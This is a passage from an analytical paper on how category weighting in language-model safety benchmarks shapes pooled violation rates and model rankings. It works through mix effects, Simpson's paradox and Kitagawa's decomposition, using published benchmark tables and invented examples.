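Some developers justify unequal prompt counts by how often each hazard occurs. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge the safety of conversations with AI companions. Sexual content is much more common in it than self-harm or manipulation, and the paper attributes the imbalance to the natural prevalence of these problems in such conversations. This defence is reasonable for a test of moderation, because a company that wants to know how many mistakes an automatic moderator would make in a typical week needs a typical mix of conversations.

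The defence does not apply easily to the older datasets. If their prompt counts had matched the frequencies in WildChat, they would have had about 120 times as many prompts about sexual content as about self-harm. In the SORRY-Bench audit, they had about three times as many. Differences in how the two sources define their categories can't easily explain this roughly fortyfold gap. AlbanianLLMSafety has about twice as many prompts about self-harm as about sexual content, the reverse of the order in WildChat.

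Frequency also varies between services. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports on a sample of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Illicit activity made up 67.1% of them, hate 13.7%, sensitive information 9.8% and erotic content 9.4%. Hate was more common than erotic content in that sample, but in WildChat sexual content is about 42 times as common as hate. The two sources used different sampling methods and category definitions, and their users may differ too. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat has sampling biases. They also cite an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice, so frequencies could be different again among young people.

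A sample that matches real traffic also leaves little material on rare hazards. With seven prompts about self-harm, a single answer moves the category rate by about 14 percentage points. OpenAI's researchers supplemented their traffic sample with a separate set of 620 prompts on biological weapons, since a detailed answer could do grave harm. Real conversations may contain almost nothing on such subjects. Of the 68 prompts from real chats in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 46 were about hate, sexual content or child exploitation and none were about indiscriminate weapons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used other prompts to cover weapons and capped the common categories, so these figures do not estimate frequency, but they give some idea of what a developer would find in real chats without searching for rare hazards.

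Yu and colleagues suggest sampling prompts in proportion to real use as one way to make an overall score easier to interpret. The score would then estimate how often a particular population of users receives harmful answers. It would still count a violation about profanity the same as one about suicide, though Yu and colleagues point out that a frequent, mild harm may matter less than a rare catastrophe.

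### Whether the counts follow severity or breadth

There is little evidence that developers usually set prompt counts by severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. A developer could include more prompts for more severe hazards without recording severity levels, but outsiders could not check this.

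The medical misuse benchmark is an exception. Its developers gave each of the ten hazards the same number of prompts and deliberately chose severe ones, so 82% of the prompts are critical or high in severity and 3.4% are low. Its pooled rate therefore weights the hazards equally but mostly reflects severe prompts, and readers can see and dispute both choices.

A benchmark can also concentrate too heavily on the worst outcomes. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark for dangerous scientific requests, finds that 76% of the questions in the earlier SafeScientist sit at the highest of five severity levels, and criticises many of them as practically infeasible catastrophes. SciHazard has questions at all five levels, including serious crimes against individuals and large-scale disruption. Although the criticism comes from a competitor, the general point holds. A catastrophe that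 nobody could cause may deserve less weight than a lesser harm that is easy to cause.

Jin and colleagues defend the unequal counts in SkillSafetyBench on the grounds of breadth. They describe the distribution of attack classes as "intentionally not balanced". They aimed to cover six domains of risk, divided into 30 categories, with attacks that actually run and leave evidence in files. Some attack methods suit some risks better than others. To make an agent trust misleading material, an attacker will usually poison a source or bias what the agent reads, while attacks on the running program mostly use malware. Requiring equal numbers of every attack class would have forced the developers to invent unnatural cases.

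This is a sound reason not to balance everything at once, but it supports less than it first appears to, because the six risk domains, the benchmark's main classification, have between 25 and 27 cases each. The imbalance is in a secondary label, the attack method. It also reflects which cases the developers could build on 47 tasks, so it is weak evidence of what attackers prefer. The overall attack success rate is a fair summary across the risk domains, but across attack methods it gives bias manipulation more than ten times the weight of data destruction.

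A broad hazard may need more prompts because a model's behaviour can vary within it. If a model responds differently to hate against different groups, a few prompts about one group will give a poor estimate of the rate for the whole category. Adding prompts about other groups improves the estimate, but it also increases the hazard's weight in a pooled rate, regardless of the hazard's importance. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring each hazard's rate with as many prompts as needed and choosing the weights afterwards.

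### Equal counts depend on how the categories are cut

SORRY-Bench and AILuminate use equal prompt counts, which remove accidental differences between categories. The weights still depend on where the developers draw the category boundaries. AILuminate, for example, puts specialized advice in a single category.

SORRY-Bench gives the same weight to categories that few people would call equally dangerous. Each category has ten prompts and a weight of 2.3%. One covers the illegal production and distribution of drugs, bombs, guns, and biological and nuclear weapons. Another covers the promotion of a religion, and Xie and colleagues' example is a request for a tweet in favour of Christianity. A third covers legal advice, and their example is a request to draft a lease for a house in New Jersey.

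A short formula gives the effect of splitting a category. If a benchmark has $K$ categories of equal size, and its developers replace one of them with $m$ new categories of that same size, the weight of the hazard changes as follows:

$$\frac{1}{K} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m}{K + m - 1}$$

Xie and colleagues put drugs, bombs, guns, biological weapons and nuclear weapons in a single category, which has 2.3% of the weight. If each had its own category, there would be 48 categories, and the five together would have 10.4% of the weight. Merging categories reduces their combined weight.

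A hazard's weight also depends on whether categories or broader domains are weighted equally. Xie and colleagues group their 44 categories into four domains: hate speech (five categories), crimes and torts (19), potentially inappropriate topics (15), and unqualified advice (five). If every category has equal weight, crimes and torts make up 43.2% of the total and unqualified advice 11.4%. If every domain has equal weight, each makes up 25%. With that 25% split equally among a domain's categories, the weight of self-harm, which belongs to crimes and torts, would fall from 2.3% to 1.3%, while the weight of medical advice, which belongs to unqualified advice, would rise from 2.3% to 5%.

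Once the prompts are fixed, merging or splitting categories can change an equal-category average but not the pooled rate. This advantage of the pooled rate is smaller when the developers chose the categories first and then wrote an equal number of prompts for each, because the category boundaries determined how many prompts each hazard got.

Xie and colleagues chose narrow categories partly so that users could set aside the ones they consider acceptable. A company that doesn't mind its model giving legal advice can drop that category and average the other 43. Zeng and colleagues took their category boundaries from outside the benchmark, using eight government regulations and 16 company policies, but this makes the weights depend on how finely regulators and companies divided each subject. A law may list many protected characteristics because that is good drafting, even if its drafters didn't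 judge discrimination to matter more than a hazard the law describes in one line.

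## Model rankings that depend on the weights when the prompts are the same

The category weights matter most when they change which of two models looks safer. Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, so each category has the same weight for both. This rules out Simpson's paradox, but the models' ranking can still depend on the weights.

### A model that is better everywhere cannot lose

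Suppose model A's violation rate is no higher than model B's in any category, so that $r_k^A \le r_k^B$ for every $k$. Take any weights $w_k$ that are zero or positive and the same for both models. Then

$$\sum_k w_k r_k^B - \sum_k w_k r_k^A = \sum_k w_k \left(r_k^B - r_k^A\right) \ge 0$$

because each term on the right multiplies two numbers that are not negative. A's weighted rate is therefore no higher than B's. If A is strictly better in at least one category with a positive weight, A's weighted rate is strictly lower.

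The proof holds whether the weights are prompt counts, equal weights, or estimates of severity, as long as both models get the same ones. Simpson's paradox, in which one model does better in every category but worse overall, can occur only if the mix of categories differs between the models. Models given the same prompts may still have different implicit weights if the evaluator drops blank replies and only one model gives any, because those weights depend on which answers are scored.

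If models A and B each do better in at least one category, their ranking is weight-dependent. Some weights will favour A and others will favour B, since an evaluator could put all the weight on a category where the preferred model wins. This matters in practice only if somebody would use the weights that change the order.

### An example with fraud, self-harm and weapons

Suppose a benchmark has 800 prompts about fraud, 100 about self-harm and 100 about weapons, and two models answer all of them.

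| Hazard category | Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 800 | 2% | 5% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 10% | 2% |
| Weapons | 100 | 6% | 1% |
| Pooled rate | 1,000 | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Equal-category average | – | 6.0% | 2.7% |

Model A gives 16 + 10 + 6 = 32 violations and model B gives 40 + 2 + 1 = 43, so A has the lower pooled rate. When the hazards are weighted equally, B's average rate is less than half of A's. Each developer could publish a correct figure showing that its own model is safer.

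To find where the order changes, let $f$ be the weight of fraud and divide the rest equally between self-harm and weapons. A's average rate on those two hazards is 8%, and B's is 1.5%. A has the lower overall rate when

$$2f + 8(1-f) < 5f + 1.5(1-f) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f > \frac{6.5}{9.5} \approx 68.4\%$$

A leads by 3 points on fraud, and B leads by an average of 6.5 points on the other two hazards, so A wins only if fraud has more than $6.5/(3+6.5)$, or about 68%, of the total weight. In general, if A leads by an average of $g$ points in the categories where it is better, and B leads by an average of $l$ points in the others, A wins only if its categories have more than $l/(g+l)$ of the total weight.

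With the other two categories fixed at 100 prompts each, B ranks first with up to 433 fraud prompts and A from 434 onwards, although neither model has changed.

The break-even weight moves a little if self-harm and weapons do not share the rest equally. It is 72.7% if self-harm takes all of the rest and 62.5% if weapons does. A therefore wins under every division of the rest when fraud has more than 72.7% of the weight, and B wins under every division when fraud has less than 62.5%. Counting every possible set of weights equally, A wins in only about 10% of them. The benchmark's 80% for fraud happens to be one of these. (All of this treats the rates as exact, which is generous for categories with 100 prompts.)

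### How many pairs swap in a published table

An invented example shows that model rankings can change with the weights, but not how often they do. Measuring that requires category rates for many models that answered the same unbalanced set of prompts. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,768 harmful prompts and reports each model's unsafe rate in nine harm categories.

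The reported percentages are precise enough to recover the number of prompts in each category. For example, one model's toxicity rate of 1.39% is one answer in 72, and the other models' toxicity rates also fit a total of 72. The categories range from 66 prompts about ethics to 304 about violence, so violence has 4.6 times the weight of ethics in a pooled rate. The effective number of categories is 7.4 out of nine, a moderate imbalance.

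The rates for four Gemma-3 models imply different prompt counts, so they are left out here. The other 20 models form 190 pairs. The following results are recalculated from the published percentages:

- In 117 pairs, one model is at least as good as the other in all nine categories, so no choice of weights can reverse them.
- In 73 pairs, each model is better somewhere, so some weights would reverse them.
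- Only 4 pairs, or 2.1%, actually change order between the pooled rate and the equal-category average.

Three of the four swaps involve the same three models, whose order reverses completely.

| Harm category | Prompts | GPT-4o | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 304 | 38.2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| Deception | 285 | 28.1% | 28.1% | 34.0% |
| Privacy | 246 | 33.3% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
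| Illegal activity | 228 | 42.1% | 22.8% | 15.8% |
| Hate | 221 | 13.6% | 24.0% | 27.6% |
| Cyber threats | 151 | 41.1% | 46.4% | 45.0% |
| Sexual content | 103 | 29.1% | 40.8% | 46.6% |
| Toxicity | 72 | 20.8% | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| Ethics | 66 | 19.7% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Pooled rate | 1,676 | 31.3% | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| Equal-category average | – | 29.6% | 31.0% | 31.3% |

GPT-4o does worse than both Grok models on violence, privacy and illegal activity, which are large categories, and better than both on sexual content and toxicity, which are small. Pooling the prompts therefore makes GPT-4o look the least safe of the three, while weighting the categories equally makes it look the safest. The category differences are as large as 26 points, for illegal activity, but they nearly cancel in the total, where GPT-4o gave only 18 more unsafe answers than Grok 4.1 out of 1,676.

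The fourth swap is between two versions of Qwen3.5 that rarely fail. The 27-billion-parameter version gave 13 unsafe answers and the 9-billion version gave 17, but six of the larger model's failures were in the small toxicity category, compared with three of the smaller model's. Weighting the categories equally therefore puts the smaller model ahead. If the larger model had given one fewer unsafe answer about toxicity, the order would not have changed.

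The published total also includes a tenth category of 92 prompts, for which the table gives no rates. When the comparison uses that total, five pairs swap instead of four.

The largest pooled gap that equal weights reverse is 1.1 percentage points, among models whose pooled rates range from 0.5% to 47.6%. Because of that wide range, the 2.1% reversal rate may be too reassuring. Many of the 190 pairs compare a very safe model with a very unsafe one, and these are easy to tell apart without a benchmark. Deniz and colleagues also chose prompts partly for how well they distinguish between models, which probably leaves fewer near-ties. A buyer choosing among similar models is more likely to encounter a pair like GPT-4o and Grok 4.1.

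The order of the models is even more stable in a second table. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models on DiagSafe, a benchmark in English and Chinese with 11 main categories. The overall rates differ from the plain means of the category rates, so these categories also have unequal weights. In 37 of the 55 pairs of models, one model is at least as good as the other in every category, so no weighting can put it behind. Recalculating the ranking with equal weights swaps none of the other 18 pairs, although GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come so close that rounding in the table could hide a swap.

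Models whose order stays the same under different weights can still differ on individual hazards. Kimi-K2.6 has an overall unsafe rate of 18.6%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a rate of 20.9%. On suicide and self-harm, Kimi fails on 13.0% of prompts and DeepSeek on 20.1%. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, DeepSeek fails less often, at 13.7% against Kimi's 16.1%. If the other ten categories are weighted equally, DeepSeek would rank ahead only if those weapons had more than about 57% of the weight. A company concerned almost entirely with those weapons might choose DeepSeek, but Kimi ranks ahead under almost any broader weighting.

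### When the parts of a score favour different models

The same arithmetic can have much larger effects when the parts of a score measure different things. Deniz and colleagues found this in aiXamine, an older evaluation framework whose safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and two check whether a classifier flags harmful language in the model's output.

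Deniz and colleagues compared aiXamine's ranking of models with the ranking on their own new prompts. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the average of all nine tests, $\tau$ was −0.016, so the rankings disagreed on about as many pairs as they agreed on. For the seven refusal tests alone, $\tau$ was 0.670, so they disagreed on about one pair in six.

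Leaving out the two language tests is the same as giving them a weight of zero. This affects the ranking so much because the language tests and the refusal tests tend to favour opposite models. Deniz and colleagues explain that a model that refuses a lot gives the classifiers little text to score, which lowers its result on the language tests, while a model that produces more text scores higher on those tests and lower on the refusal tests. The models' overall scores on aiXamine were also close together, with many above 95%, so small differences on two tests could change many models' ranks.

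*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) covers capability instead of safety. It introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 existing benchmarks and labels each question by subject, skill and cultural setting. In a test of 15 open models on nearly 33,000 English questions, 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5%) changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

This figure is much higher than the 2.1% for SSP-Bench, but it measures something different. Comparing model rankings on two individual subjects is like putting all the weight on science and then all of it on art and sports, a change few evaluators would make. The 29.5% therefore indicates how often models have different strengths. The number of swaps under less extreme weights depends on how large those strengths are.

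The same researchers also tried milder changes. They repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the subject proportions of two other evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. A model's average accuracy on the English questions varied by 3.4 percentage points across the four methods. The models stayed in roughly the same order, but some changed rank. When the researchers chose questions on legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form writing to suit a hypothetical legal chatbot, a different model ranked first than on the set balanced by subject.

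Models with similar overall scores can have quite different strengths. Among pairs of models whose overall English accuracy differed by at most five points, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but the median gap within a subject was 4.7 points. These pairs are the easiest to reorder by changing the weights.

Model rankings also change from one category to another in safety benchmarks. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark with seven main risk categories, reports such changes when the prompts are adversarial. It also reports that illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate, at 18.3%, but the highest rate of violations that a user could readily act on, at 13.3%. An evaluator who gives illegal activities a low weight because models fail less often there would also give a low weight to the category that most often produces unsafe answers a user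 could readily act on.

### How weights compare with prompts and judges

Category weights are one of several choices behind a safety score. In their comparison of judges, Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired each of the five benchmarks' prompt sets with each of the five scoring methods to separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring. This gave 25 combinations for every model.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 models. The median standard deviation in the unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when they changed the scoring method and kept the prompts fixed, compared with 9.9 points when they changed the prompts and kept the method fixed. The scoring method caused more variation than the prompts for 8 of the 13 models. They call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

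Even the smaller figure reflects more than category weights, because prompt sets also differ in wording, difficulty and subjects. In the SSP-Bench table, where only the weights change, switching from the pooled rate to equal weights moves a model's rate by a median of 0.6 points and at most 2.8. The studies used different models and prompts, and a change between two averages is not the same measure as a standard deviation. Still, the contrast suggests that someone checking a surprising score should look at the judge before the weights.

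A harsher judge can raise every model's unsafe rate without changing their order, so rankings have to be checked separately. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions judge out of this comparison because it marks nearly everything as unsafe. Under the remaining combinations, the safest model, Gemma-2, always ranked among the safest three of the 13. Two models altered to remove their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one model trained for finance moved across nine places.

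*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found a similar pattern after a smaller change, rewording the judge's instructions. It compared rankings of six models on HarmBench under 12 wordings. The average $\tau$ between rankings was 0.89, which means that two rankings disagreed on the order of about one pair of models in eighteen, mostly pairs in the middle. The four swaps among 190 pairs in SSP-Bench correspond to a $\tau$ of 0.96. On this evidence, rewording the judge's instructions can change a ranking at least as much as equalising moderately unequal weights.

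The effect of wording on the overall rate of harmful answers also depends on the weights. On HarmBench's copyright prompts, the different wordings moved the rate by 39.6 points. If an evaluator gives copyright 20% of the weight, the wording can move the overall rate by about eight points through that category alone, compared with about two points at a weight of 5%.

Benchmarks also agree less about how models rank in some categories than in others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked models on one category at a time and found that the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. Giving more weight to privacy therefore makes the overall ranking depend more on which benchmark supplied the privacy prompts and judge. A narrow lead based on privacy is hard to trust for this reason, though that doesn't justify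 neglecting the category.

### A bias study that invokes Simpson's paradox

Researchers sometimes use the name "Simpson's paradox" for any total that hides a bad result in one group. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) use it in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They trained three language models to avoid gender bias and then tested whether the models' answers about other traits, such as age, disability and physical appearance, had changed.

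The test, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half are ambiguous, meaning the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer and the right choice is "unknown" or something similar. The other half are disambiguated, meaning the passage gives the answer. A model can show bias on an ambiguous question by guessing in line with a stereotype.

Overall accuracy improved for every trait in all three models. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, however, all three got worse.

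| Model | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions | All appearance questions | Ambiguous share that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% | 78% |

The accuracies come from Paraschou and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them with the break-even formula.

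These results do not meet the strict definition of Simpson's paradox, which would require accuracy to fall on both kinds of question and still rise overall. Accuracy on disambiguated questions rose for every trait in every model, so none of the study's results qualify. For physical appearance, the overall change lies between a loss on ambiguous questions and a larger gain on disambiguated ones, as expected of an average.

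Paraschou and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an overall relationship may "reverse or disappear" when the data are divided by context. Their practical warning holds under either definition. A reader of only the overall figures would conclude that training against gender bias had helped with physical appearance too, and would miss Llama's 14-point loss on the questions where a stereotype is most likely to fill a gap in the passage.

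The result depends on the weights. If 65% of the appearance questions had been ambiguous instead of half, and accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, Llama would have got worse overall, while Mistral and Qwen would still have improved.

The strict paradox was impossible for Qwen, because it gave 788 valid answers to each kind of question both before and after training. Mistral comes closer to meeting the conditions for it. Before training, its answers often didn't follow the required format, and Paraschou and colleagues calculated accuracy from the valid answers only. Ambiguous questions made up 51.5% of Mistral's valid answers about appearance before training and 50.0% afterwards, so the two accuracy figures use slightly different weights. If both kinds of question had been weighted equally throughout, Mistral's gain would have been 7.1 points instead of the reported 6.5.

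## Mix effects and Simpson's paradox when the prompts differ

When two models answer the same prompts, a model that is better in every category always gets the better pooled rate. This is not guaranteed when the prompts differ, because each model's pooled rate then has its own category weights. Two models that behave identically can get different pooled rates, and a model that is safer in every category can get the worse pooled rate.

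### How a change of mix moves an average

*Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox* (Armstrong and Wattenberg, 2014) opens with an example from American wages. Between 2000 and 2013, the median weekly wage rose by 0.9% after inflation, yet the median at every level of education fell, by between 1.2% and 7.9%. This happened because the workforce became more educated. The number of employed people with at least a bachelor's degree grew from 27.8 million to 37.0 million, while the number in the least educated group fell from 8.8 million to 7.0 million. Graduates earn more, so their larger share of the workforce raised the overall median.

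Armstrong and Wattenberg use the term "mix effects" for the influence that the relative sizes of groups have on a total, alongside the values within the groups. For two pooled violation rates, the groups are hazard categories and the sizes are their shares of the prompts:

$$\text{pooled rate}_A - \text{pooled rate}_B = \sum_k w_k^A r_k^A - \sum_k w_k^B r_k^B$$

The mix effect is the part of this difference that comes from the weights $w_k$, and the rate effect is the part that comes from the category rates $r_k$. Simpson's paradox is the extreme case, in which model A is better in every category and still worse in total:

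$$r_k^A < r_k^B \;\text{ for every } k, \quad\text{but}\quad \sum_k w_k^A r_k^A > \sum_k w_k^B r_k^B$$

Smaller mix effects may do more damage than a full reversal, because they are harder to notice. Armstrong and Wattenberg give the example of wages that drop by 1% overall but by only 0.5% in every group. Two falls of different sizes seem unremarkable, whereas an analyst who saw an overall rise and a fall in every group would investigate.

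The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in *Science* in 1975. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. datascience4psych's *ODD*, an online statistics lesson, gives the counts for six departments, where the gap is wider, at 44.5% to 30.4%. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and men led by less than four percentage points in the other two. The two departments that admitted more than half of their applicants received 51% of the men's applications and 7% of the women's.

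In Berkeley's graduate admissions data, the mix effect is strong enough to reverse the overall comparison between men and women, though this is not a strict Simpson's paradox because men had higher admission rates in two departments. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* recalculates the averages with the same department weights for both sexes, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

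### A safer model with a higher violation rate

Suppose one evaluator tests model A mostly on requests for risky advice, and another tests model B mostly on requests about weapons. Both use the same judge, and the prompts within each category are equally difficult.

| Hazard category | Model A: violations | Model A: rate | Model B: violations | Model B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 180 of 900 | 20% | 30 of 100 | 30% |
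| Weapons | 1 of 100 | 1% | 18 of 900 | 2% |
| Both together | 181 of 1,000 | 18.1% | 48 of 1,000 | 4.8% |

Model A has the lower violation rate in both categories, but its pooled rate is almost four times B's. This happens because both models fail far more often on advice than on weapons, and advice makes up 90% of A's prompts but 10% of B's.

Giving both models the same weights removes the reversal, whatever the weights are. Let $a$ be the weight of advice, with $1-a$ left for weapons. In percentage points, the weighted rates are

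$$A: \; 20a + 1(1-a) = 1 + 19a \qquad\qquad B: \; 30a + 2(1-a) = 2 + 28a$$

and the difference, A minus B, is $-1 - 9a$. This is −1 point if only weapons count, −10 points if only advice counts, and somewhere in between for every other weighting. With A's own mix for both models, the rates are 18.1% and 27.2%. With B's mix they are 2.9% and 4.8%, and with equal weights 10.5% and 16.0%.

A smaller difference between the mixes than 90% versus 10% can also reverse the ranking. If advice stays at 10% of B's prompts, A looks worse once advice exceeds 20% of its own. This difference is enough because the two categories differ much more in difficulty than the two models do in safety. A reversal is possible only if A's highest category rate is above B's lowest, as 20% is above 2% here.

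A had one violation in 100 answers on weapons, and one more would bring it level with B at 2%. The gap between the models is less than one standard error on weapons, about two on advice, and more than nine in the pooled results. A significance test on the pooled rates would therefore strongly support the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for separating the two effects in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age structure and how much from the risk of dying at each age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her two-part formula, which in the notation for violation rates is

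$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_k^A + w_k^B}{2}\left(r_k^A - r_k^B\right)}_{\text{rate effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{r_k^A + r_k^B}{2}\left(w_k^A - w_k^B\right)}_{\text{mix effect}}$$

The rate effect multiplies each difference in rates by the average of the two weights. The mix effect multiplies each difference in weights by the average of the two rates. The two effects add up exactly to the gap between the pooled rates, because multiplying out the brackets cancels the terms that pair one model's weight with the other model's rate and leaves only $w_k^A r_k^A - w_k^B r_k^B$.

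For models A and B, the steps are as follows.

| Hazard category | Average weight | Difference in rates (points) | Rate effect | Average rate | Difference in weights | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.5 | −10 | −5.0 | 25% | +0.8 | +20.0 |
| Weapons | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5% | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Total | – | – | −5.5 | – | – | +18.8 |

A's pooled rate is 13.3 points higher than B's. A's better behaviour lowers the rate by 5.5 points (the rate effect), but A's larger share of advice prompts raises it by 18.8 points (the mix effect).

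With only two categories, the mix effect is the difference in advice shares multiplied by the difference in difficulty: 0.8 × (25 − 1.5) = 18.8. It is zero if the mixes are the same or if advice and weapons are equally hard on average. For the Berkeley departments, the same formula splits the men's lead of 14.2 points into a rate effect of −3.6 and a mix effect of +17.8.

The rate effect also equals the gap that would remain if A and B both had the average of their two prompt mixes, which makes it easier to interpret. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) explains this for death rates, where age structures take the place of prompt mixes. The average of A's and B's mixes is half advice and half weapons, so −5.5 is also the gap between their equal-category averages of 10.5% and 16.0%.

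Averaging the weights is one convention, and others give different numbers. Kitagawa also had a three-part version with an interaction term. If B is the baseline, the rate effect uses B's weights and is −1.9, the mix effect uses B's rates and is +22.4, and the interaction is −7.2. The interaction arises because A's extra prompts are mostly in the category where its lead over B is larger. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), an economics paper that uses both versions, notes that the symmetric formula splits the interaction equally between the other two parts. Adding −3.6 to each gives −5.5 and +18.8 again.

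An evaluator could also use A's weights, which would make the rate effect −9.1. The 5.5-point estimate of A's safety advantage therefore depends on the choice of weights, but A is safer with either set because it is better in both categories. If each model were better in one category, the sign of the rate effect could also depend on the weights.

Safety results often appear as ratios instead of differences. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of these methods, describes a corresponding split for ratios, the ratio of adjusted rates multiplied by a factor for the mix. A's pooled rate is 3.8 times B's, but with equal weights the ratio is 0.66, so the mix factor is about 5.7.

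Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the proportions, not individual answers. Anyone can apply it to two safety results if the developers have published the prompt count and violation rate for each category.

### Where prompt mixes differ in practice

A new version of a benchmark can change the mix of prompts abruptly. For example, hate fell from 63.2% of the prompts in MLCommons' v0.5 benchmark to 8.3% in AILuminate v1.0. A model with the same rate in each category on both versions could get two quite different pooled rates, and its developer might wrongly report progress or decline.

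Benchmarks in different languages often come from different teams with different category lists. The Albanian benchmark described earlier gives self-harm 13.4% of its prompts, whereas no category in the Kazakh one has more than 9.8%. A difference between a model's overall violation rates on the two could therefore come from the mix of categories as well as the language. AILuminate avoids this problem by using equal prompt counts in each language.

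Even two models that receive identical prompts can end up with different mixes if an evaluator drops some of the answers. Paraschou and colleagues report how often each model gave a valid answer, meaning one in the required format. After they trained Mistral 7B against gender bias, its share of valid answers rose by about 11% for questions about age but only 5% for questions about disability. Qwen's share barely changed for any trait. If an evaluator pooled only the valid answers, the weights of the traits would therefore change after training for Mistral, but hardly at all for Qwen. Chouldechova and colleagues mention another case, in which researchers removed answers that contained only a technical marker, because their judge had labeled them harmful. Removing them was sensible, but it changes the weights if such answers are more common in some categories than in others.

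Dropped answers alone can reverse the ranking only if many are dropped, at least with numbers like those above. Suppose models A and B each receive 500 advice prompts and 500 weapons prompts, with the same category rates as before. If every answer counts, the pooled rate is 10.5% for A and 16.0% for B. A's rate exceeds B's only if a filter or a failing judge removes at least 367 of A's 500 weapons answers. Removing fewer would still narrow the gap.

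Human red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, may choose their own topics. Their mix of topics then depends on what interests them and probably on what works, since a tester who finds a weak spot has a reason to stay there. Staying there would raise the overall success rate without any change in the model. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a jailbreak study with 160 prompts in 16 equal categories. Without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model, but in some categories, such as adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%. A team that spent most of its time on adult content would have reported a much higher overall success rate.

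Incident rates from live traffic depend on who uses a service and for what. Hate was more common than erotic content in OpenAI's sample of safety-related ChatGPT prompts, but far less common in WildChat. When companies report harmful answers per million conversations, each company's rate depends on its users' requests as well as its model.

Mix effects can also distort comparisons within a single model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models refuse requests, asks whether models refuse more often when a prompt mentions a particular demographic group. A group that appears mostly in toxic prompts will have a high refusal rate simply because models refuse toxic prompts. The audit therefore calculates an adjusted rate, which gives every group the toxicity mix of the whole benchmark:

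$$\text{adjusted refusal rate for group } g = \sum_t P(t)\, P(\text{refusal} \mid g, t)$$

where $t$ is the level of toxicity and $P(t)$ its share of the benchmark. The difference between the observed and the adjusted rate is the part that comes from the mix. Suppose a model refuses 80% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 20% of those about another, the model refuses 50% and 20% of them. The model isn't sensitive to the group at all, and the whole 30-point gap is a mix effect.

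Clear published examples of a strict reversal between two models' overall safety scores are hard to find. Paraschou and colleagues use the term "Simpson's paradox", but their results do not meet the strict definition. Reversals may also go unnoticed, because readers need both models' category counts and rates to detect them. The case for checking rests more on the arithmetic and on large mix effects elsewhere than on known cases of reversed safety rankings.

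### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory to describe a more general form of the problem. They compare attack success rates to survival rates in a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, doctors care because the two rates are evidence about future patients. The observed rates are estimates, and comparing them is meaningful only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. A larger trial would not make two-year survival on one treatment comparable with three-year survival on the other.

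For attacks on AI models, Chouldechova and colleagues define the underlying quantity by three components. These are the criteria for success, a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. In the simplest case, with one answer to each request, the attack success probability is

$$\alpha = P_{x \sim D}\left[\text{the answer to request } x \text{ meets the criteria}\right] = \sum_k P_D(k)\, \rho_k$$

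where $D$ is the distribution of goals, $P_D(k)$ is the share of goals in hazard category $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the chance of success in that category. The category weights are part of the definition of $\alpha$. In the example, A's 18.1% estimates the chance of a violation when nine requests in ten seek advice, and B's 4.8% estimates it when one in ten does. Another 10,000 prompts in the same proportions would make both estimates more precise without making them any more comparable.

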